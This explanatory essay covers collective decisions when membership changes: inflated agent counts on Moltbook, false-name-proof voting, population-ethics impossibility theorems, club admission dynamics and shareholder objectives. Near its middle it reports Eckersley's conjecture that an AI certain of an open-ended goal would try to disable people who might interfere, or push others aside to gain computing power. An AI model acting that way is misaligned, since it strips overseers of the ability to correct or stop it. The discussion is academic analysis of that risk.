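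Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, attracted wide attention in early 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz found that a badly configured database gave anyone full access to the site's records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that these agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner.

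Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system, and people could post as agents by sending the site a simple request. Fortune (2026) reported that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that a handful of operators could have inflated what looked like a population of independent agents.

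The average of 88 agents per owner matters less for a vote than how unevenly the agents were distributed. If 170 owners, 1% of the total, had run 5,000 agents each, they would have controlled 850,000 agents, enough to win every majority vote. The number of owners is also uncertain, since a person can open more than one account. An objective that averaged the wishes of Moltbook's members would therefore have had at least two very different values, one for agents and one for owners. Nobody outside the company could have calculated the second until the database leaked.

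### Voting rules that extra identities cannot exploit

A group that can't tell who is behind each name might look for a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to vote under several names. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, call a rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting the same ballot again under other names. They combine this with participation, which means that no voter can gain by staying away, as happens in the no-show paradox. Scoring rules satisfy participation but not false-name-proofness.

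A short proof shows how restrictive the combination is. Suppose the company has voted, and somebody adds a second ballot identical to the company's.

1. If the company cast the second ballot, false-name-proofness requires that it like the new result no better than the old one.
2. If a real newcomer with the same preferences cast it, participation requires that the newcomer like the new result at least as much as the old one.
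3. The company and the newcomer have the same ranking, without ties, so the two results must be identical.

The result therefore depends only on which rankings the members submit, not on how many members submit each one. A thousand votes for quieter fans and one for the heat pipe produce the same decision as one vote for the fans and a thousand for the heat pipe. If the rule must also treat both options alike, it can't choose either, because swapping their names leaves the same two kinds of ballot. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove in general that no rule that always picks a single winner can meet all three requirements.

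A lottery can meet these conditions, but only by ignoring most of what the voters want. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer showed the form such a lottery must take if it treats voters alike and voters may also submit extra ballots that differ from their own. With some fixed probability, the lottery picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

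Suppose 999 members rank the fans first, then the pipe, then the power line, and one member ranks the pipe first, then the power line, then the fans. Even if the rule always draws a pair, the fans win only a third of the time, because the dissenter turns both contests involving the fans into coin tosses. The pipe wins half the time, because everyone prefers it to the power line, so the most likely winner is an option that only one member in a thousand ranks first.

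Groups can do somewhat better when preferences have a simple structure. The members could set a default of 4 hours for the data centre and change it only if all of them want more or all want less, in which case they choose the member's ideal closest to 4. The company would gain nothing by submitting a thousand extra entries for 10 hours, because the residents and the council would still want less than 4. If the company leaves, the remaining ideals are 0 and 2, so the centre runs for 2 hours. But if a hundred real companies joined and wanted 10 hours, the centre would still run for 4. The rule avoids the impossibility by favouring one option, which the members have to agree on in advance.

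A similar result holds for choosing any number of projects from a list. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work by Fioravanti and Massó on voters whose opinion of each project doesn't depend on which others go ahead. If the rule must also make honesty worthwhile, treat all projects alike and leave every combination possible, only two rules remain. One approves a project if at least one voter wants it and the other only if every voter does, so a single voter can get every project approved under the first rule or block them all under the second.

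Objectives that reward equality have the same weakness. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) considers people who split their wealth among several accounts or shell companies. One person who owns everything could divide it between two accounts equally, or put 90% in one and 10% in the other. Ordinary inequality measures give the second split a higher score, although the same person owns everything in both cases. The paper proves that any measure unaffected by such splitting can depend only on total wealth, so it can't show how that wealth is distributed.

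If the company divides itself into two subsidiaries, total wealth and total profit stay the same because the split doesn't create any more money. But the split can inflate a total of members' preferences, since each subsidiary can ask for the full 10 hours. An objective that adds up quantities such as money is therefore much harder to inflate than one that adds up preferences, but it can't take account of what members want beyond those quantities.

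### Ways to limit extra identities

The alternative is to keep an ordinary scoring rule and make it harder to create extra identities. Wiz suggests rate limits and identity checks for sites such as Moltbook. A group that verified every member as a distinct person could use any scoring rule, but it would lose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who lack the right documents. Yaish and colleagues note that some people use several identities to protect their privacy rather than to cheat. Verification also can't stop a person from selling a vote. It is unclear how it would apply to companies or AI systems, so they would have to be left out or counted in some other way.

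Counting principals gives each owner of AI agents one vote, however many agents the owner runs. On Moltbook this would have cut the electorate from 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 owners. It is probably the best simple rule for agents that only carry out their owners' wishes. It is harder to apply to an agent that serves a company and ten thousand of its customers at once, and if the principal is a company, there is again the problem of overlap between the company, its owners and its staff. The rule also gives AI systems no weight of their own, which would be a mistake if some of them turn out to have interests that matter.

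A third approach ignores voters' identities and discounts ballots that look alike. Bara cites recent work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer on rules under which exact or near copies gain no extra influence. In the data centre example, merging identical ideals would reduce the three entries at 10 hours to one and restore the answer of 4 hours. It would also count 40 households that sincerely wanted silence as one. And because only identical ideals are merged, the company could still get 7 hours by asking for 10, 11 and 12 hours under three names.

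Bara's experiment suggests that more sophisticated versions can also go wrong in both directions. When only the similarity of the reports' appearance changed, the number of groups found by a duplicate-removing method changed by about 1.4 on average. When the number of truly independent sources changed fourfold, it changed by only 0.04. Bara proves that no method can reliably tell copies from independent agreement using the reports alone, and concludes that a system needs some record of where each report came from. For members' preferences, that record would have to show who controls each name, which is the information the group was trying to do without.

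Charging for each vote avoids the need for records, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention it as suited to blockchain systems. The fee has to be large enough that an extra name isn't worth buying. In the data centre, a second entry would reduce the company's cost from 36 to about 20, so the fee would have to be about 16, in the same units. But the council gains only 5 from being a member, because the centre would run for 5 hours without the council, at a cost to it of 9, and runs for 4 hours with it, at a cost of 4. A fee of 16 would therefore keep out the council as well as the company's second name. The group could make each member's first vote free, but then it would have to know which votes came from the same member.

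## When the decision itself changes who the members are

Even after a group settles who its members are, its own decisions can change the list. If the data centre runs all night, some residents will move away, and if it takes on more work, the company will start up more AI agents. Membership that changes this way is endogenous, while exogenous membership changes for outside reasons, as when a phone's battery runs flat. A group with endogenous membership can raise its score either by serving its members better or by changing whose scores it counts.

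### Raising the average by expelling the dissatisfied

Three members rate their situation at 9, 8 and 1, so the average is 6. If the group expels the third member, the average rises to 8.5, although neither of the others is any better off. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an algorithm that maximises the average score of whoever is present will favour any option that makes the third member leave, such as giving it the worst hours.

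The running objective, which averages over time, has the same flaw. If all three members stay for ten days, the average is 6. If the third leaves after one day, the average over the 21 member-days is about 8.1, so driving that member out early raises the score.

Adding scores instead of averaging them helps here, because the expulsion lowers the total from 18 to 17. But, as with the planner's sum J, the result depends on where the scale's zero is set. If every score were 5 points lower, the expulsion would raise the total from 3 to 7. For a member that can leave, the natural zero is how well off it would be outside. If every score measures the gain over leaving, the total falls when the group expels someone who is better off inside and rises when it releases someone who would be better off elsewhere.

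A group that ranks its options by average score can change whose scores are averaged. In the table, expelling the third member would reduce that member's score to 0. Someone who scores 2 outside the group could join and score 5 without affecting anyone else. Three former members left long ago, when each scored 9.

| Whose scores the group averages | No change | Expel the third member | Admit the newcomer |
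|---|---|---|---|
| Present members | 6.00 | 8.50 | 5.75 |
| Present members and anyone the decision removes | 6.00 | 5.67 | 5.75 |
| The three initial members | 6.00 | 5.67 | 6.00 |
| Everyone ever present, including the former members | 7.50 | 7.33 | 7.14 |
| Everyone who is a member under at least one option | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

If the objective also counts members who leave, the group is no longer rewarded for expelling people, but it still turns the newcomer away, even though the newcomer would gain and nobody would lose. If the objective counts only the initial members, the group is indifferent to the newcomer, however badly the newcomer would fare. Once the initial members have all left, this objective counts nobody still in the system.

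Counting everyone who was ever a member lets scores that nobody can now change affect the decision. If the former members had left with scores of 1 instead of 9, admitting the newcomer would raise the average from 3.5 to about 3.7, so the group would admit the person it now refuses. It is hard to see why today's admissions should depend on how satisfied former members were decades ago. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal population ethics*, exclude such effects with a condition they call independence of the utilities of the dead.

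The approach in the last row of the table gives the best results. It counts the same people under every option, so leaving and joining become ordinary changes in the scores of a fixed group. But it needs a score for each person outside the group as well as inside. A company that leaves the data centre can rent machines elsewhere, so it still has a score. If someone ceases to exist, the group can score the whole lifetime, as Blackorby and colleagues do, and an early end may then lower the score. However, a child who is never born, or an AI agent that nobody ever starts, has no lifetime to score.

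### Total, average and critical-level objectives

A planner can create either a community of 10 members, each with a welfare of 8, or a different community of 20 members, each with a welfare of 5. None of the members exists yet. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it.

| Objective | What it adds up | 10 members at 8 | 20 members at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Each member's welfare | 80 | 100 |
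| Average | Each member's welfare, divided by the number of members | 8 | 5 |
| Critical level of 3 | Each member's welfare minus 3 | 50 | 40 |

The larger community is better under the total objective, and the smaller one is better under the other two. The critical level, c, is the welfare at which adding a member makes the outcome neither better nor worse, provided that the addition affects nobody else. Blackorby and Donaldson derived a family of such objectives in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). The total objective is the case where c is 0. The two communities score equally when 10(8 − c) = 20(5 − c), which gives c = 2. The larger community is better when c is below 2, and the smaller one is better when c is above 2.

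A planner who maximizes average welfare can end up adding a miserable member instead of contented ones. Suppose 10 members already exist at a welfare of 8, and the planner must add either one member at −5 or 20 members at 5. The average would be about 6.8 with the miserable member and 6 with the contented ones, so the planner adds the miserable one. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. A critical level of 3 can lead to it too, because adding 100 members at 2.9 lowers the score by 10, while adding one at −5 lowers it by only 8.

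### The repugnant conclusion and an impossibility theorem

The total objective has a different problem, which is that it ranks a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a small population, however good the lives in the small one are. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 1,000 people at a welfare of 1 have a total of 1,000, while ten people at a welfare of 90 have a total of only 900.

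One might hope to find a better formula, but Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that limit what any formula can do. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any welfare-based ranking of populations that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive implications. A simpler theorem of his, which Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates, has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

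- Quality: there is at least one equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and also adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people are at the lowest level, it is at least as good to have everyone at the middle level instead.
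- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

No ranking of populations meets all four. To see why, suppose the population that satisfies the quality condition is 10 people at 90.

| Step | Population | Condition that supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 90 | – |
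| Raise the ten and add 990 others | 10 people at 91 and 990 at 1 | Dominance addition |
| Equalise | 1,000 people at 2 | Inequality aversion |
| Raise everyone | 1,000 people at 3 | Egalitarian dominance |

If 990 extra people aren't enough for the inequality condition, the planner can add more. No step makes things worse and the last step makes them better, so 1,000 people at welfare 3 are better than 10 at 90. But a welfare of 3 is very low, so under the quality condition the 10 people at 90 are at least as good as the 1,000 at 3. The comparisons form a cycle, like the majority votes on the fans, pipe and power line.

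Every objective therefore violates at least one condition. The total objective violates quality. The average objective violates dominance addition, because the first step lowers the average from 90 to 1.9. An objective with a critical level of 5 also violates dominance addition. A group could instead reject inequality aversion, but it would then have to accept that helping any number of people at the bottom could not justify bringing ten people down from 91.

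Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so they could easily give up the quality condition. In response, Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces that condition with one that is harder to reject. The new condition excludes what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people in agony. A total objective also leads to this conclusion, since ten people at −90 and 2,000 at 1 have a total of 1,100, while ten people at 90 have a total of only 900.

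The other conditions of the 2011 theorem are also modest. One is egalitarian dominance. Under another, a slight loss to one person can be outweighed by raising enough others from barely good lives to very good ones. A third allows a slight loss to one person if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. Under the last, there is some number of bad lives that is no better to add than any number of good ones. However, the theorem assumes that small steps connect high levels of welfare to low ones. Some philosophers deny this and hold that no number of barely good lives can outweigh an excellent one.

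### What Harsanyi's theorem adds when membership varies

The populations in these theorems are certain, but a planner seldom knows exactly who will exist. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, point out that most policies affecting population size are decisions under uncertainty. Harsanyi used attitudes to risk to derive a weighted sum of utilities for a fixed group. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, extended his approach to varying populations.

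*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, by Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, reaches a similar result without assuming that the group or its members follow expected-utility theory. It requires that the group can compare any two certain outcomes, treats people alike, doesn't reverse its ranking over tiny differences in welfare, and counts adding a person as neutral in at least one case. The group must also rank one gamble at least as high as another if the first is at least as good however events turn out.

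The main premise is that a gamble is better if it gives better chances to the people who will exist whatever happens and doesn't affect anyone whose existence is uncertain. In one example, two states of the world are equally likely, and Ann exists only in the first.

| Gamble | First state | Second state | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
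| g | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

The choice between f and g doesn't affect Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under f and of 1 or 9 under g, so g is better for him, yet f scores higher on the average objective. Averaging halves the contribution of Bob's welfare when Ann exists, and g gives him 9 only in that case.

From these premises, Gustafsson and colleagues prove that the group must maximise

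the expected value of [the sum of φ(uᵢ) − φ(c) over everyone who exists],

where uᵢ is a person's lifetime welfare and φ is an increasing function. This determines a good deal. The group must add across people and take expected values across states, everyone has equal weight, and average objectives are excluded. For a group that accepts the premises and settles φ and c, one fixed ranking covers every outcome and every membership. The comparison of the data centre's best totals with and without the company depended on an arbitrary zero, and c is the number that would have settled it.

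The theorem does not determine the critical level c or the function φ. If φ is welfare itself, the choice between 10 members at 8 and 20 at 5 switches when c is 2. If φ is the square root, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off, it switches when c is about 2.7. A critical level of 2.5 favours the smaller community in the first case and the larger in the second. The theorem also assumes that welfare is comparable between people. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, in *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*, also start from given comparisons between individuals, and their theorem shows how those comparisons determine the group's ranking.

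The open parameters matter in practice. Klenow and others, cited by Gustafsson and colleagues, added up everyone's welfare and concluded that population growth had recently raised the total more than rising living standards had. With a critical level above zero, each additional person would contribute less, and the conclusion might reverse.

### Why efficiency is ambiguous when people may not exist

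A group that can't agree on c might try to avoid these comparisons and require only Pareto efficiency, so that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2004), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, show that even this is ambiguous. If one person consumes 1 unit of a good in one outcome, and two people consume half a unit each in another, it is unclear whether the second person loses anything in the outcome where only the first exists. They therefore define two kinds of efficiency:

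- An outcome is P-efficient if no feasible alternative is better for some potential person and worse for none. This counts people who are never born, so it needs a utility for being unborn.
- An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative is better for someone who is alive in both outcomes and worse for nobody who is alive in both.

Going from two people to one makes the first person better off. Under A-efficiency nobody else counts, so having two people is inefficient. Under P-efficiency the second person also counts. If living on half a unit is better than being unborn, the second person loses from the change, so both outcomes are efficient.

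P-efficiency makes it hard to call a population too large. Golosov and colleagues prove that if everyone alive is better off than they would be unborn, and the unborn are indifferent to what others consume, no alternative that leaves any of those people out can be an improvement. If being unborn is better than living, no alternative that adds people can be an improvement.

A-efficiency doesn't require assigning utility to those who are never born, but its comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a server has room for two of three possible AI agents, and the designers have three plans.

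| Plan | Agent a | Agent b | Agent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 2 |

Plan 2 beats plan 1 because b, the only agent in both, is better off under plan 2. Likewise, plan 3 beats plan 2 because of c, and plan 1 beats plan 3 because of a. If these are the only feasible plans, none is A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues think such cases are rare.

The two definitions can also differ greatly on which numbers of children are efficient. In slides on the same work, Golosov and colleagues (2006) consider a parent choosing how many children to have, each with a fixed income of their own. Only the number the parent likes best is A-efficient. If life is better than being unborn, that number and every larger feasible number are P-efficient, and if it is worse, that number and every smaller one are. Golosov and colleagues also show that an outcome with the highest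 critical-level score is P-efficient if c equals the utility of being unborn. A planner who uses P-efficiency therefore still needs a value for not existing, much like the critical level the planner hoped to avoid.

### Whether a powerful AI should have one utility function

Eckersley argues from the impossibility theorems that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice, and systems that allocate doctors' time, which affect how long people live and how many children they have. Any complete ranking violates at least one strong ethical intuition, and he thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which one while people disagree so much.

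He doesn't think learning the objective from people would solve this. Supervisors who share the four intuitions will give answers that form a cycle, but training will still fit a single ranking to them. Learning from the people who exist now may also commit the system to ignoring those who don't exist yet. Mixing a total objective with an average one also fails, because only the total grows with the population. An exchange rate that balances them today would let the total dominate once the population was much larger.

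Eckersley proposes making the system's objective explicitly uncertain. One way is to leave some comparisons open. He proves that in a cycle like the one above, the system must leave at least two open. If it left open only the choice between 10 people at 90 and 1,000 at 3, the other three comparisons would settle that choice. Another way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Each ranking fails at least one of the four conditions, so the four chances of failure add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of k steps, the largest chance of failure is at least 1/k.

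The system also needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Eckersley suggests taking the action that is most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Maximising expected value instead would remove most of the effect of the uncertainty. A system that gives critical levels of 1 and 3 equal probability and averages the two scores has a single utility function again, and behaves exactly like one that is certain the level is 2.

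One can reply that the same theorems apply to every way of choosing a policy, with or without a utility function. If the system does nothing, some population still results. If it asks its supervisors, they face the same four populations and the same cycle. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem doesn't assume that any two populations can be compared, so leaving comparisons open doesn't satisfy his conditions either. Eckersley largely concedes this, writing that rules based on uncertain rankings must "sometimes violate the constraints, at least by inaction", but he argues that such a system would not sacrifice the same intuition every time.

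Gustafsson and colleagues warn that incomplete rankings tend to let an agent make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose a system prefers one population to another only if the first scores higher at every critical level from 1 to 3. It can't rank 20 members at welfare 5 against 10 at welfare 8, so it may switch from a plan for the first to a plan for the second. It can't rank 10 members at 8 against 20 at 4.8 either, so it may switch again. It would then have exchanged 20 members at 5 for 20 at 4.8, which is worse at every critical level. The system could avoid this by remembering which plans it has given up, but its choices would then depend on its history, as they do in Pitis's fix for members with different discount factors.

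The reply shows that uncertainty can't make all four intuitions true together, but the design still makes a difference, because a system that stops to ask leaves the choice with people who can argue about it and change their minds. How often it would need to stop depends on the options. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers the possibility that all the main theories favour the same climate policy, in which case the paradoxes would not affect that decision. Eckersley expects less agreement, and thinks the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support systems.

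He also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He thinks an agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disable others who might interfere, while an uncertain agent will tolerate them unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either claim. Among other options, he suggests that a very capable agent that can't decide could do research to break the tie, but an agent that needed many computers for that research might have its own reasons to push others aside.

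## When present members choose the next ones

Population ethicists usually imagine a planner outside the group who decides who will exist. In most organisations, the present members choose the next ones. The newcomers then vote on later decisions, including whom to admit after them, so a member who looks ahead will judge a candidate partly by how it is likely to vote.

Suppose the data centre's members stop adding up their costs and choose the hours by majority vote. The residents' ideal is 0 hours, the council's is 2 and the third member's is 10, so the middle ideal wins and the centre runs for 2 hours. Two more companies, with ideals of 11 and 12, then apply to join. If both joined, the middle ideal would be 10. The council's cost would rise from 0 to 64 and the residents' from 4 to 100, so both vote against the companies, which lose by two votes to one.

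The newcomers could win the vote by bringing a large enough benefit. If they helped pay for the second power line, and this was worth 70 a year to each existing member (in the same units as the squared costs), the council would gain 6 by admitting them. The company would support them anyway, so they would be admitted. The residents would lose 26 a year but could not prevent the admission.

### Refusing a good candidate for fear of the next one

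The council's decision is harder if others will apply later. Suppose a swimming pool and a laundry, with ideals of 5 and 6 hours, apply this year, and four companies, with ideals of 9, 11, 12 and 13 hours, will apply together next year. Each round of admissions gives every existing member a yearly benefit of 20, and nobody can expel anyone.

| Members | Hours chosen | Council's cost | Council's benefit | Council's net gain |
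|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the pool and the laundry | 5 | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| With the four companies as well | 9 | 49 | 40 | −9 |

Once the pool had joined, its ideal would be the middle one. It would lose 16 and gain 20 by admitting the four companies, so it would vote for them, and they would get in by three votes to two. The council would therefore gain 11 for one year by admitting the pool and the laundry, then lose 9 in every later year. It refuses unless its yearly discount factor is below 0.55. The group stays at three members, although the council and the company would both prefer a group of five if it were sure to stay that size.

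In *Dynamic voting in clubs*, Roberts (2015) analyses such situations in general, assuming that people join in a fixed order, such as seniority, and that those later in the order are keener on a large group. The European Union's eastward expansion roughly fits this, since a country further east has more to gain from admitting its own eastern neighbours. Roberts proves that, under these assumptions, majority voting has an equilibrium in which the median member's choice wins each vote. Membership then only grows or only shrinks until it settles, so it never cycles.

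A group may stay at its present size because its median member likes that size best, which Roberts calls an extrinsic steady state. In an intrinsic steady state, the median member would prefer another size but fears what would happen after the change. The table adds numbers to one of his examples.

| Present size | Median member's favourite size | What a patient group does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Stays |
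| 11 | 10 | Shrinks to 10 |
| 12 | 10 | Shrinks to 10 |
| 13 | 12 | Stays |
| 14 | 15 | Grows to 15 |
| 15 | 15 | Stays |

In a group of 13, the median member's yearly loss is the squared difference between the group's size and 12, so staying at 13 means a loss of 1 a year. Shrinking to 12 would mean no loss for a year, but the remaining 12 members would then shrink the group to 10, for a loss of 4 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 10 from staying and 36 from shrinking. The median member would choose to shrink only with a discount factor below 0.25. Yet at least seven of the 13 would vote for a size of 12 if it could last.

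In 2012 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built on this reasoning in a theory that also covers constitutions and ruling coalitions. In their theory, an arrangement is stable if the people with the power to change it don't prefer any other stable arrangement. In the table, most members want 12, but that size wouldn't last. 13 is stable because the only other sizes that last, 10 and 15, are further from 12.

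### Clubs that want to grow and clubs that want to shrink

Members of clubs that share the cost of something everyone can use tend to want more members. If a sports ground costs €1,200 a year, ten members pay €120 each and twelve pay €100. New members also shift the club's other decisions, but those decisions already match what the median member wants, so a small shift does that member very little harm. Roberts shows that the median member of such a club always wants it to grow a little. The club therefore stops growing before it has admitted everybody only when its members fear the admissions that would follow.

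Resting points of this kind are fragile. A club slightly above such a point never returns to it, and any unexpected event that upsets the balance makes the club grow. Roberts left open what happens when members expect such shocks. In *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015) later allowed both payoffs and political power to change at random, and proved that a voting equilibrium still exists if people and institutions can be put in a suitable order.

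Partnerships and workers' cooperatives may want to shrink, because fewer members means a larger share for each. Suppose a firm has 37 partners, needs at least 10, and expels the most junior first. If partners would lose a lot by leaving, the majority cuts the firm to 20. It stays at that size because the ten most senior partners, who would like to expel the other ten, can only tie the vote. If partners would lose little by leaving, the 19 most senior expel the other 18, and a year later the ten most senior expel the other nine. The 19th partner casts the deciding vote for the first cut knowing that he will be expelled in the second.

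### Voting for friends and enemies

In Roberts's model the order of admission is fixed, so members choose only how many people to admit. Barberà, Maschler and Shalev's *Voting for Voters* lets members choose which candidates to admit. In its model, one member's vote is enough to admit any candidate, nobody leaves, and everyone knows how many elections there will be. Each period spent with a friend is worth 1 to a member, and each period with an enemy is worth very slightly less than −1.

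Even under these rules, members can do better by making a friend wait. In one example, three founders hold two elections. The first founder has one friend among the candidates, the second has two and the third has four, and all these friends would bring in enemies of the founders. The third founder gains by admitting his four friends in the first election, because they bring in only three enemies. With those three already coming, the second founder's friends would add only one more, so he admits his friends too. The first founder then has no reason to wait either. The founders finish with scores of −14, −10 and −2. If they had all waited until the last election to admit their friends, they would have scored about −5, −3 and 1.

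Members could agree to wait, and threaten to admit every candidate if anyone broke the agreement. Barberà and colleagues doubt that such threats are always credible, because carrying one out would wreck the society for everybody.

A founder can even benefit from admitting an enemy. Another founder has five friends, each with a friend of his own whom the founder dislikes. If the founder admits only the five friends at the first of four elections, they admit their own friends at the second, and the founder scores about 4. These later arrivals like a candidate called d but delay admitting him because he would bring in e, whom they dislike. If the founder admits e, his enemy, at the start, the later arrivals would have no reason to delay admitting d. The founder's five friends dislike d, so they keep their own friends out until the last election, and the founder scores about 11. The five friends'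 decision to wait is close and depends on enemies counting slightly more than friends, so the example doesn't show that such votes usually turn out this way.

### What a vote on membership maximises

Roberts also compares these votes with what a planner would choose. The planner's objective changes with the membership if the planner counts only present members, but stays the same if the planner counts everyone who might ever join.

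Voting can maximise the total utility of everyone who might ever join only under strict conditions. Newcomers must pay their whole gain from joining as an entrance fee, and the existing members must share the fees equally. The group's size must not affect outsiders, and the median member's gain or loss from any change must equal the average. The group then moves directly to the size with the highest total utility and stays there.

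The last condition matters in the data centre. Suppose the companies with ideals of 11 and 12 bring no other benefit but would together pay 176 a year to join. The existing members would lose 96 in total, so the fee is more than enough to compensate them. But an equal share of the fee is only about 59, and the council loses 64, so it still votes no. An unequal split that gave the council 65 would get the companies admitted.

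The members could instead admit the newcomers without giving them a vote, and keep both the fee and the 2-hour day. Roberts expects existing members to favour this where there are no entrance fees. He adds that majority decisions aren't always good, so new voters might sometimes improve them even for existing members.

### When membership keeps drifting

Roberts's clubs can get stuck because they can only grow or shrink by whole members. Gieczewski (2020), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, studies organisations that people can freely join and leave, such as cities and trade unions, and whose policies can change by any amount. In his example, a town's tax rate of 20% attracts residents whose median voter wants 18%. A rate of 18% would attract residents whose median voter wants 16%, and so on until the rate settled at, say, 10%. The first median voter may prefer 20% to 10%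 and so be afraid to make the first cut.

Gieczewski proves that in an equilibrium where the median voter's choice prevails, this fear can't stop the drift. The median voter can cut the rate by a tiny amount. Her gain is roughly proportional to the cut, and she loses much less by handing control to someone whose wishes are almost identical to her own. The rate therefore keeps moving until it reaches a level that the median resident doesn't want to change.

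The fear does slow the drift. Suppose the median resident always wants a rate that is 70% as far from the resting point as the current rate. Voters who ignored the future would halve the distance in about two elections. If elections are frequent, Gieczewski's formula for quadratic losses gives a halving time of about 18 years for voters with a discount rate of 5% a year, and about 9 years at 10%. An observer could easily mistake a rate moving this slowly for one that had settled.

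Whether a group drifts or stalls may therefore depend on how finely its rules can be adjusted. Gieczewski gives the example of a country where only the rich can vote, and voters always want to extend the vote to slightly poorer people. Small steps eventually lead to full democracy if the law can set any income threshold, but reform may stall permanently if the law can only use a few broad categories, such as landowners or taxpayers.

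The policy an organisation settles on need not suit most of its potential members. In another of Gieczewski's examples, moderates make up 60% of the population, but extremists tolerate a moderate policy more readily than moderates tolerate an extreme one. The organisation ends up with a fairly extreme policy and 28% of the population as members, none of them moderates.

Departures can also keep an organisation from abandoning a failing policy. In *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023) model an organisation that must decide when to stop an experiment. Each failure makes everyone more pessimistic, but it also drives out the most doubtful members, so the experiment may continue forever. A different danger arises when incumbents fill the vacancies themselves. In Cai and Feng's model, from *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, one member retires in each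 period and the others elect a replacement. All members value a candidate's quality equally, but whichever type of member is in the majority controls how the organisation's gains are shared. A majority that is one retirement away from losing control therefore has a reason to prefer a weak candidate of its own type.

### When changing shareholders can agree

A listed company's owners may change every day, yet economists usually give it one objective, maximising its market value. Under some conditions, any set of owners would all agree on this objective.

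Suppose two people each own half of a company that can pay out €100 now or €120 in a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The later payment is worth about €109 today. An owner who wants money now can sell her half for about €54.50, more than the €50 she would get from the immediate payout, so even she prefers the later payment. Constantine and Patience, the couple with different discount factors, disagreed because they had to enjoy the same benefits at the same time. Shareholders can trade, so they only need to agree on which plan is worth most, and anyone who buys their shares will agree too.

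The argument works only if every pattern of returns that the company might produce has a market price, the company is too small to affect those prices, and it affects its owners only through their wealth. If nothing on the market resembles a proposed project, its owners may disagree about its value, and the company has to decide whose valuation to use. In 1974 Jacques Drèze proposed using the valuations of the final shareholders, who hold the shares after trading. In 1979 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed using those of the initial shareholders, who hold them before trading.

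Suppose Ann thinks a change of plan would add €10 million to the company's value and Bob thinks it would remove €5 million. Ann owns 80% before trading and 20% afterwards, and Bob owns the rest. If the company weights their estimates by initial shares, the change is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = €7 million, so the company goes ahead. If it weights them by final shares, the change is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −€2 million, so the company drops it.

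The advantage of Drèze's choice is that the final shareholders live with the results. But who they are depends on the plan, since people buy shares in companies whose plans they like. Grossman and Hart's initial shareholders are known from the start, but many of them are about to leave. If trading continues, one year's final shareholders are the next year's initial ones, and they may want to drop the plan they inherited.

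### Jensen and his critics

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a company needs a single objective because nobody can maximise several things at once. A manager told to serve shareholders, staff, customers and the town can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group benefited. The objective he proposed was the company's total long-run market value, counting both debt and shares. He expected managers to treat staff and customers well because a company that mistreats them loses value. He left pollution and monopoly mainly to governments.

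His point about accountability is strong. It shows that a company needs some way to trade one goal against another, but a weighted sum of profit, wages and quiet nights would also be a single objective. Market value has the advantage of taking its weights from prices, so the company doesn't have to renegotiate them whenever its owners change. But anything without a price, such as the residents' sleep, gets no weight unless it affects the company's revenue.

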